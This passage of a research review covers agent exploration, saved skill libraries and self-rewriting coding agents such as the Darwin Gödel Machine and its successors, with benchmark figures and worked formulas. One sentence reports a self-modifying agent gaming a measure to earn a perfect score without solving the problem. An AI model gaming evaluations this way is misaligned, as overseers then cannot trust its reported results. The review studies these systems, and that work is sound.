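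Agents may also see something useful and ignore it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In 97.54% of runs on one of them, AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b read in the documentation that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it used the command in only 0.53% of runs. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

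Agents may sometimes avoid an answer key because using it looks like cheating. But that wouldn't explain why the prompt that most encouraged agents to investigate what they found also gave the best results on the original command-line tasks, which had no hidden answers. When solutions were added to those tasks, more reasoning also helped, raising gpt-oss-120b's use of them from 11% to 37%. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them less likely to look, apparently because they went straight to editing. Engländer and colleagues tested three mid-range models, and stronger ones might be more attentive.

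The strongest models have improved quickly at exploring for a purpose. In March, Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to act to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. People can solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% at launch. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%.

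In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a run with the second harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with a harness that also preserves earlier reasoning (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

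The difference between the two harnesses suggests that some of what looked like poor exploration was poor memory, since an agent that can't remember why it pressed a button learns little from the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the same point about GPT-5.6, whose scores tripled when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got their result by having models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. None of these changes added a reward for curiosity or updated the models' weights.

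But every ARC-AGI-3 game has a way to win that its designers chose, even if the player has to discover it. ARC Prize describes the games as closed-ended. They test whether an agent can work out what somebody else wants done, rather than whether it can find something worth doing.

### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents they had no task and could do what they wanted. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. Agents could save and search memories and message a human operator. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself for the next one.

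The runs fell into three groups. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants leave a chemical that repels other ants, and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it traced the code by hand and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. In the remaining seven, the agent mostly wrote philosophy about its own nature.

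The agent's behavior depended more on which model it used than on chance. All the runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all the runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider thinks these habits probably reflect the models' training data and design. The set-up also encouraged some of them. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and as existing in cycles, and the agent had little to explore except its own memory and the operator. An agent with a laboratory or a game world might have behaved quite differently.

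The experiment shows that a language model can set itself a goal and pursue it for a while without being assigned a task. Ten cycles are too few to show whether it would eventually move from one subject to another, as a learner guided by its own progress would. The models' weights also didn't change, so an agent that spent one run on ants was no more likely to choose ants in the next.

### Does pretraining replace an early curiosity drive?

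Byrnes's argument for a curiosity drive applies to a learner that starts with no knowledge. A language model gains much of the knowledge such a learner lacks during pretraining, when it first learns to predict text. GPT-4 could propose a sensible next step in Minecraft from its first request, without a long period of random digging. Minecraft is an easy case because people have written so much about it. ARC-AGI-3 is harder because Chollet designed its games to avoid language and outside knowledge, but GPT-6 Astra still explored them efficiently.

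Pretraining may not fully explain that. Developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, and some of that training may have rewarded exploration. The small models in Ye and colleagues' experiment were pretrained too, and they explored badly. Pretraining seems to provide enough knowledge to start exploring, which a capable model can use when its task gives it a reason to. It doesn't reliably lead a model to explore when the task gives it no reason to.

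Developers can train that habit directly. Ye and colleagues alternated ordinary task training of their small models with training that rewarded the share of checkpoints an agent discovered, with one round of exploration for every five of tasks. This is close to a curiosity drive, although people had to list the checkpoints. Qwen3-4B's average success rate was 73.9% after training on tasks alone and 77.2% after the mixed training, and it rose to 79.5% when the agent could explore before each task. In the failed runs of one of the two models, the agent trained only on tasks repeated itself in 63.4% of its actions and never recovered from an error, while the agent with mixed training repeated itself in 24.9% and recovered 20.1% of the time. So developers have a commercial reason to give language-model agents a curiosity drive, even if the agents can do without one, because it makes them better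 at ordinary work.

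## Do saved skills add up to greater ability?

Exploring well does an agent little good in the long run unless it saves what it learns. People who expect agents to develop without limit hope that saved skills will compound, with each one making the next easier to learn, as arithmetic does for algebra. But skills might only accumulate, leaving the agent able to do more things but no better at learning new ones.

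### What a skill looks like now

Voyager saved skills as bare programs, but today a skill is usually a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file begins with the skill's name and a one-line description that helps an agent decide whether to open the skill, followed by instructions in prose. The folder may also hold scripts, templates or reference documents.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 47,150 distinct skills in public collections and company contributions. A revision later that year (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million, but removed duplicates only within each source. The typical instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long, and about 60% of the downloadable skill folders contain only an instruction file. The average skill scores 6.2 out of 12 on the revision's quality scale.

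A good skill gives the model a procedure it probably wouldn't come up with by itself. In one *SkillsBench* task, agents had to identify which river stations flooded, using US government streamflow data. Without the skill, agents invented their own thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill names Log-Pearson Type III, the standard distribution among US hydrologists, and includes code for fitting it. With the skill, agents passed 68.5% of the time.

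### How a library changes

An agent that maintains its own skill library has to extract skills from its experience, check them, find the right ones for each task, and revise or delete those that don't work.

Skill extraction often starts from failures. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested mainly on agents working with hospital records. After every 48 attempts, a language model labels each failure with a specific cause, such as "left out the date filter" rather than "wrong answer", so that the label points to a correction. The model then proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing one skill.

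GRASP checks each proposal on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. Let F₀ be the number of previously failed tasks that the agent passes with its current library, and R₀ the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. F and R are the same counts with the proposed edit in place. An edit qualifies only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

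Suppose F₀ is 3 and R₀ is 2. An edit that gives F = 8 and R = 2 qualifies because it fixes five more tasks without increasing the number of failures among the others. An edit that gives F = 12 and R = 4 has a larger net gain, seven rather than five, but GRASP rejects it because R went up. GRASP applies the qualifying edit with the largest net gain.

Once a library has more skills than fit comfortably in the context window, the agent needs a way to choose among them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, combine a skill's relevance to the task with its track record, which they call utility:

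score = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × utility

Utility is a running average of how well the agent did on tasks for which it had the skill. A skill with relevance 0.9 and utility 0.2 scores 0.48, so it ranks below one with relevance 0.6 and utility 0.7, which scores 0.66. The agent receives the three highest-scoring skills.

Such a track record can mislead, because a worthless skill will look useful if the system happens to retrieve it for easy tasks. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by randomly leaving out some of the retrieved skills during training. This makes it possible to estimate what each skill adds, and whether two skills that work well separately interfere with each other.

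Revision carries a different risk, because an edit that helps with current tasks may remove something that a later task needs. SELM therefore analyses each type of task separately and changes only the skills relevant to that analysis. It then tests the whole revised library on tasks set aside for testing, and keeps the new version only if the score improves.

SELM also retires a skill when its utility falls too low, or when the model that maintains the library has cast more votes against it than for it. Retired skills go to a "graveyard", and no new skill can use their names. This should stop the system from repeatedly adding and deleting the same skill, though the same bad advice could presumably return under another name.

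### Skills written before the first attempt

*SkillsBench* is the best-known test of whether skills help. The February version tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks from 11 fields, with 7,308 attempts in total, all marked by automatic tests. Agents worked without skills, with skills that people had written, or with skills that the agents wrote themselves.

| | February 2026 | Revised version |
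|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Average pass rate without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Average pass rate with human-written skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Effect of self-written skills | −1.3 points on average (five combinations) | −8.1 to −11.5 points (three combinations) |

In a February study by Li and colleagues, human-written skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 points on average, while the agents' own skills gave no average benefit. The researchers concluded that models can't reliably write the procedural knowledge that helps them.

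But Li and colleagues instructed the agents to work out what knowledge the task required and write these skills, in one to five documents, before trying to solve it. The agents had no failed attempts or test results to learn from, so they could write down little beyond what the model already knew. Some of the advice was vague, such as using pandas, a common data-analysis library, for data processing. The result is good evidence that a model gains little from writing itself a manual in advance, but it is hardly evidence about learning from experience.

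The revised version has the same limitation. One session wrote the skills and a fresh session used them. The first session could look at the task's files but was told not to solve the task. This arrangement seems to cause much of the larger drop. In ten of the twelve attempts that Li and colleagues examined closely, the agent never looked at the skills. In another case, the agent used up the attempt writing skills. Some skills also contained errors presented with confidence. One gave a 3D scan's units as millimetres, which made the agent's answer wrong by a factor of 1,000, although the benchmark's test later changed to accept that reading too.

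*SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the February version in the newsletter Evaluating Evals, questions the other half of the result. For every skill file that the reviewers examined, the same person had written both the file and the task it served. One file, for comparing hedge funds' holdings, mentions the same two quarters that the task asks about. The benchmark also gives the agent a suitable skill each time, whereas in practice the agent has to find one among many. The review therefore says that the 16.2-point gain may be an upper bound. It adds that the most impressive gain, 51.9 points in healthcare, rests on two tasks. It also notes that the benchmark leaves out most legal, clinical and managerial judgement because its tasks need automatic tests.

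The revised paper states that contributors must write skills independently of the benchmark and that automatic checks reject skills containing solutions. These rules address the worry about leaked answers better than the worry that the skills fit the tasks too conveniently. Independent replication, which *SoK* calls for, is hard because the tasks keep changing. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) says that, because of these changes, its *SkillsBench* scores aren't directly comparable with those in two earlier papers.

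The review takes as given that models can't reliably write useful skills, but it doesn't examine when they wrote them, which matters a great deal.

### Skills learned from attempts

Agents that write skills after trying a task can do much better. On MedAgentBench, where agents look up patient records and place orders, GRASP raised the open model gpt-oss-120b from 40.6% to 88.8% and four other models by 17 to 40 points. SELM raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 31.5% to 50.7% on SkillsBench tasks. The same model reached only 36.3% with a human expert's guide to the benchmark, and 34.5% with a guide that it wrote once and never revised.

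These gains depended heavily on checking. Both teams switched off the step that tests an edit before accepting it:

| | No skills | Skills without the check | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP on MedAgentBench (gpt-oss-120b) | 40.6% | 40.1% | 88.8% |
| SELM on SpreadsheetBench (Claude Opus 4.6) | 44.3% | 42.5% | 56.5% |

In both cases, an agent that wrote skills from experience and kept them unchecked did about as well as one with no skills. Unchecked learning can still help, since GRASP reached 63.5% when it applied up to four unchecked edits after each batch instead of one. Moll and colleagues also had the system run all its checks but ignore the results when choosing an edit. That version reached about 70%, so the extra computing doesn't explain the full system's lead.

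A check wasn't enough by itself either. Moll and colleagues added GRASP's check to five other methods of learning from experience, including some that only accumulate notes. All five improved on familiar kinds of task when they considered one proposal at a time, but none improved on unfamiliar kinds. GRASP improved on unfamiliar kinds from 8.7% without skills to 56.3%. Moll and colleagues credit the combination of checking with a small library, averaging five skills, that the system can edit and prune.

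This goes some way towards the cumulative selection that Byrnes couldn't find in released models in 2025. The system drops bad ideas, keeps good ones, and starts each round from the improved version. But it relies on the benchmark to judge which ideas are good. GRASP's model sees the expected answer when it diagnoses a failure, and both systems use official scores to decide which edits to accept. An agent working in an office would rarely have expected answers or official scores, so these results support the view that an agent's improvement is limited by its evaluator.

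GRASP's results outside medicine support the same conclusion. With gpt-oss-120b, success rose from 23.3% to 51.7% on simulated household chores and from 20.7% to 41.3% on online shopping. It rose by five points on database queries, and only from 48.6% to 49.5% on operating a computer through typed commands. Moll and colleagues think skills helped most where tasks recur and their effects are easy to verify, and that they didn't help with typed commands because the range of possible actions is open-ended. Four environments and one model are too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds, skill libraries will help least in settings where an open-ended learner would have the most to discover.

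### How reliable a library has to be

An invented example shows why unchecked skills can cancel out. Suppose an agent uses one saved skill on each task. A good skill rescues 30% of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have failed, and a bad skill ruins 30% of those it would otherwise have passed. If the agent passes a share b of tasks without skills, and a share p of its skills are good, the library changes its pass rate by

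0.3 × p × (1 − b) − 0.3 × (1 − p) × b = 0.3 × (p − b).

The library therefore helps only if the share of good skills is higher than the agent's pass rate without them. An agent that passes 40% of tasks needs a library in which more than 40% of the skills are good, while one that passes 80% needs more than 80%. The same library, with 70% good skills, would affect different agents like this:

| Pass rate without skills | Change from the library |
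|---|---|
| 20% | +15 points |
| 40% | +9 points |
| 60% | +3 points |
| 80% | −3 points |
| 90% | −6 points |

The break-even point also depends on how much damage a bad skill does. If bad skills ruined 60% of tasks instead of 30%, the agent with a 40% pass rate would need 57% of its skills to be good.

Real skills won't follow such a neat rule, but a skill can do more harm to an agent that already performs well. In the February version of *SkillsBench*, human-written skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that this may happen when a skill complicates something the model already handles well.

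Checking raises the share of good skills. If half of the skills an agent writes are good, and a check accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, 90% of the library will be good. Writing more skills of the same quality can help less and less. If the agent with a 40% pass rate added successive layers of skills, each 70% good and acting on whatever the earlier layers achieved, its pass rate would rise to 49%, then 55%, then 60%, approaching 70% but never exceeding it. To exceed 70%, the agent would have to write or select better skills.

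### Making room for more

Good skills also share limited space in the context window. In the revised *SkillsBench*, scores rose 19 points on tasks that came with two or three skills and 10 points on tasks with four or more. The tasks were different, so the number of skills may not have caused the gap. In a more direct example, the library in a SELM run grew from five skills to ten while accuracy stayed at 17.5%. In the next round, the system added only two skills and voted four down, and accuracy rose to 30%.

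SkillSmith makes room by turning shared instructions into tools. A tool's code runs outside the context window, so the agent has to read only a short description of what it does. Suppose k skills each contain the same passage of ℓ tokens. SkillSmith can replace the passage with a tool whose description takes d tokens, plus a call of c tokens in each skill. The saving per skill is

ℓ − c − d/k.

Suppose three skills each use 200 tokens to correct for merged column headings in a table. If one shared tool replaces those instructions, with a 60-token description and a 20-token call in each skill, the net saving averages 160 tokens per skill. The correction also becomes more dependable, because a program does it the same way every time.

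On OfficeQA, which tests numerical reasoning over documents, a mid-sized Qwen3.5 model scored 52.7% without learned skills, 63.9% with a rival system that revises only skills, and 72.2% with SkillSmith. When Wei and colleagues removed the part of SkillSmith that makes skills compete for space, the library grew from 20 skills and tools to 28, and accuracy on a second benchmark, SealQA, fell from 33.7% to 26.6%. Some of that drop may have come from worse choices of skills for each task rather than from the library's size.

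### What happens over longer runs

GRASP went through its training tasks five times. Its accuracy rose above 85% on the third pass and then stabilised. Two simpler systems added notes after failures and never checked or removed them. As their memories grew, the useful notes became a smaller part of what the model had to read, and accuracy ended up below that of the agent with no notes.

*PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test of 20 rounds of learning on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. In PILOT, one copy of a model supervises while another does the work. The supervisor can correct the worker in the middle of a task and save a skill at the same time. The prompt includes instructions on how to reuse and record experience, so the agent doesn't decide for itself that experience is worth keeping. After each round, PILOT keeps only the new skills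 that came from attempts that passed the benchmark's tests.

The best pass rate so far rose from 66.3% to 80.9% with GLM-5.1 and from 68.5% to 80.9% with Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.1 first reached 80.9% in round 14 and Kimi K2.6 in round 13, and neither went higher in the remaining rounds. Over the whole run, GLM-5.1's library grew from 62 skills to 83, and Kimi K2.6's grew from 50 to 81. The agents also became quicker, producing over 40% less text per task by the end.

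A best-so-far figure can't fall, so it would hide any decline after the peak. Luck also raises it, since the best of many rounds will usually beat the first even if the agent has learned nothing. Luck probably explains only a little of the gain, though, because Pi, a simpler harness with the same model, instructions and starting skills, improved by only 2.3 points. The bigger limitation is that the 89 tasks never changed. An agent could improve a lot by storing what it learned about those particular tasks, and the experiment doesn't show how it would do on others.

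SkillSmith's results are more encouraging about how long gains can last. It was still improving on the last day of a six-day run on WildClawBench, whose tasks take 15 to 50 steps and several tools, while a rival system, SkillClaw, stopped improving between the second and fourth days. Six days is too short to tell whether SkillSmith would have levelled off soon after.

Wei and colleagues also ran a 100-round test, disturbing the tasks at round 30 and damaging a tool at round 60. The full system recovered to nearly 70% accuracy with fewer than 28 skills and tools. Without the part that manages space, the library grew past 80 and accuracy fell from 68% to below 35%. This is the largest reversal in any of these experiments, but it followed deliberate damage, so growth alone may not have caused it. An unmanaged library may be safe while conditions stay the same but very hard to repair when they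 change.

### Compounding or accumulating

Skills in these systems build on one another to some extent. Voyager's smelting program calls its furnace program, and SkillSmith's new tools make further skills possible. SELM also writes "meta skills", which summarise patterns across several ordinary skills. Removing them lowered its accuracy on SpreadsheetBench from 56.5% to 53.1%. GRASP's large gain on unfamiliar kinds of task is probably the best evidence that a library can hold something more general than a list of solutions.

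That generality has narrow limits, because the agent had largely learned how to operate one particular system. Skills from MedAgentBench carried over well to a second version of the same benchmark. They didn't help on FHIR-AgentBench, which also uses hospital records but expects agents to call tools in a different way. The agent scored 47.2% there with the skills and 51.5% without them.

For ability to compound in the stronger sense, an agent with a good library would have to become better at writing skills. None of these experiments measures that, but they suggest that a library's quality depends mostly on the model that writes it. On unfamiliar tasks, gpt-oss-120b scored 77.8% with skills written by GPT-5.4 and 56.3% with skills it had written itself. Stronger models did worse with skills written by weaker models than with their own. Hu and colleagues found something similar when Claude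 Opus 4.6 maintained the library for a small Qwen3 model, whose score on *SkillsBench*, counting partial credit, rose from 20.5% to 31.3%. A frozen model's ability to write skills may eventually limit how much its library can improve.

So far, saved skills mostly accumulate rather than compound. They can make an agent far better at recurring tasks, and sometimes at related ones, but most gains that researchers have tracked for long enough have levelled off. A direct test of compounding would give an agent a long series of new tasks of similar difficulty and count how many attempts it needs to learn each new skill. If the hundredth skill took clearly fewer attempts than the tenth, the library would be helping the agent learn.

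## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

A skill library adds to an agent's harness but doesn't change the rest of it. If an agent writes poor skills because people gave it a poor procedure for writing them, saving more skills won't fix the procedure. A coding agent could fix it, because the harness is itself a program. The hope is that changes that make the agent a better programmer will also help it make better changes to itself later.

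### Changing only after a proof

The idea is older than language models. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will be useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a measure of success called utility. A typical choice of utility at time t is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step:

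u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

The searcher tries proofs until it finds one showing that switching to a new program now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then switches, which may replace the proof searcher too. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of searching longer for something better, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. This keeps the machine from making a small improvement that would prevent a larger one.

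This guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some changes that would help. A real machine would also run out of time and memory long before it found most of the proofs that exist.

Language-model agents have a more basic problem, which is that nobody has axioms that describe a language model well enough to prove whether a change to the agent will help. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help, or it might confuse the agent, depending on the task and how the agent's model was trained. The effect can still be measured by adding the tool and counting how many tasks the agent solves.

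### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with this kind of experiment. It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each new version then goes through five steps:

1. **Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
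2. **Diagnosing its logs.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, including the benchmark's hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. **Editing the code.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Testing in stages.** The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
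5. **Entering the archive.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The system discards the rest.

Showing o1 the hidden tests creates a risk that the answers will end up in an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and changes and found no sign of this.

The odds in the first step come from a formula. Let αᵢ be the share of tasks that agent i solves, and nᵢ the number of its children that can still edit code. Every agent with a score below 100% gets a weight:

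wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

The first factor rises with the agent's score and equals one half at a score of 50%. The second falls as the agent has more children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Here is the calculation for an invented archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score | Children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Chance |
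|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 17% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 35% |

B is the most likely parent, even though C scores higher, because C already has four children. With no children, C would have a 73% chance of being chosen. Even A keeps a reasonable chance, which is how the system applies the stepping-stone argument.

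### What it achieved in 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from Python software projects that people have confirmed are solvable. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents' code in both experiments. The agents also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when attempting SWE-bench, but on the cheaper o3-mini when attempting Polyglot.

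The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on 200 SWE-bench tasks. OpenHands, the best open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked, scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small set of tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The final score is higher on the small set partly because picking the best of many agents on a few tasks favours lucky ones. Three runs of the search gave fairly consistent scores on the small set, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

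A human programmer might have thought of many of the changes. One agent gave its editing tool a command that replaces a single passage of text, so it no longer had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. The command makes no edit if the passage appears more than once. Many later agents descended from this one. Another change made the agent check its work before finishing. If it had changed nothing, or only test files, it started again, up to three times in all. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

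Two of the final agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, did worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so the agent doing the editing never improved. Another had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. A third kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

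| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (small set) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always choose the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive matters most. Without it, the system barely improved on SWE-bench and didn't improve at all on Polyglot, because one bad edit made all the later ones harder. Self-editing often goes wrong even in the full system, where only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. In the first two cut-down versions, only 32.5% could.

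The result for the original agent fits less well with the idea that each improvement makes the agent better at improving itself. An ordinary search with an improver that never changed still produced about 60% of the full system's gain on each benchmark. Its progress tapered off early, so letting the improver change did help. The comparison also somewhat favours the full system, because the versions had equal numbers of iterations but different budgets. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without an archive or without a changing improver cost about $10,000.

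### Do the changes carry over?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvements depended on the model used in the search by running the agent from the SWE-bench run with other models. With o3-mini, the original agent scored 23.0% and the evolved one 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, a larger gain than with the model used in the search.

The agent from the Polyglot run helped other models much less. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of just over one point could easily be noise. The search may mostly have found workarounds for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

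Transfer between the benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, but the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files, and what an agent learns from them may also help with Polyglot's small exercises, while the reverse is less likely.

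All these scores are low by current standards. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) began one search with an agent that already solved 53.2% of the full SWE-bench Verified using GPT-5 mini, a small model. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) reached 71.7% on Polyglot tasks held back from the search, using GPT-5.5. SWE-bench has also become less informative, because newer models may have seen its solutions during training. Iacob and colleagues did their main coding experiment on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of long engineering tasks. GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, passes 83.0% of the held-back DeepSWE tasks in a simple harness that no search has improved.

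### What the agent could not change

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its prompts, tools and workflow, but not its model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and admitting agents to the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept these rules fixed mainly to save computing power, since testing a new selection rule could require running a whole search under it.

The diagnosis step is also fixed. The o1 model writes the request describing what to improve in a parent, following instructions that people wrote specifically for coding agents. An agent can get better at carrying out these requests, but it can't change how the system generates them.

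*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues mathematically that if the model, the code repositories and the test feedback are fixed, one unchanging program with access to them could simulate a system like this, including every edit and the growth of its archive. Rewriting its own code therefore doesn't let the system compute anything that an unchanging program with the same resources couldn't. This limit still leaves plenty of room for an agent to get better, just as a bad chess program and a very good one can run on the same computer.

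The fixed benchmark causes more trouble in practice. In a separate experiment meant to stop the model from making up results from tools it hadn't used, one agent got a perfect score by gaming the measure without solving the problem.

Later systems have loosened several of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, without a long search beforehand. Three others keep the archive but change other parts of the method.

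### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that scores well on coding tasks will also be good at producing better agents. Wang and colleagues tested this on finished searches by correlating the score the system had used to judge each agent with the best result that any of its descendants achieved. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score predicted the descendants' success perfectly, and 0 would mean that it did not help predict their success. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on a 60-task set from SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot.

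Their Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole family instead. The name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The system adds up the tasks passed and failed by everyone in an agent's clade and estimates the clade's promise as

passes / (passes + failures).

Suppose agent X solved 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children solved 15 of 60 each. Agent Y solved 20 of 60, but its children solved 30 and 34. X's clade has passed 60 of 180 tests, or 33%, and Y's has passed 84 of 180, or 47%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula makes X about three times as likely as Y to be the next parent, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose Y. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, since the Darwin Gödel Machine could also choose Y's successful children directly.

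For each clade, the system randomly draws a number from the range of success rates that fit the clade's results so far, then picks the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so it sometimes gets picked again.

The clade estimate predicted descendants' success better, with correlations of 0.778 on the SWE-bench set and 0.626 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the most successful descendant from the estimate. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the advantage shrinks on SWE-bench (0.512 against 0.406) but grows on Polyglot.

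The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from editing. After every task, it decides whether to test an existing agent on another task or create a new agent, so it runs few tests on agents that do badly. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead puts each new agent through a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the early ones.

Wang and colleagues gave both systems the same starting agent, the same models and 800 task attempts:

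| | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 CPU-hours | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

The time saved is large, but part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parent agents. The difference in quality is small. On SWE-bench it is two tasks out of 60.

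A longer search, with ten times as many task attempts (8,000, across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified), raised the score by only about eight points, from 53.2% to 61.4%. To check whether the gain was specific to those tasks, Wang and colleagues tested the final agent on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, leaving out any tasks that the two share. Most of the gain carried over: the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, slightly above the 39.6% of a leading human-designed agent using the same model.

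Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to each clade's true potential could do what a Gödel machine does. This result assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable, and that only the final agent's performance matters. The actual system has only a rough estimate of that potential, so it lacks the original machine's guarantee, although it has the same aim.

### Making the improver editable

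Using coding tasks to judge an agent that edits its own code makes some sense, because both require similar skills. The argument fails for other kinds of work. An agent could become much better at writing poems, for example, without getting any better at modifying its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. There is no fixed diagnosis step. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase and has access to the results of earlier versions. It can change how it analyses failures, what it remembers, and how it decides what to try next.

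On coding, this made little difference. Over 80 iterations, the system's score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system did respectably given that it wasn't designed specifically for coding, but it improved no faster than the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The other tests were further from programming. In one, the agent predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. In the other, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search used a walking task, and the final test asked the agent to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which works best if the robot jumps. These are the median scores from five runs of 100 iterations, on tasks held back from the search:

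| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with instructions that people rewrote for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
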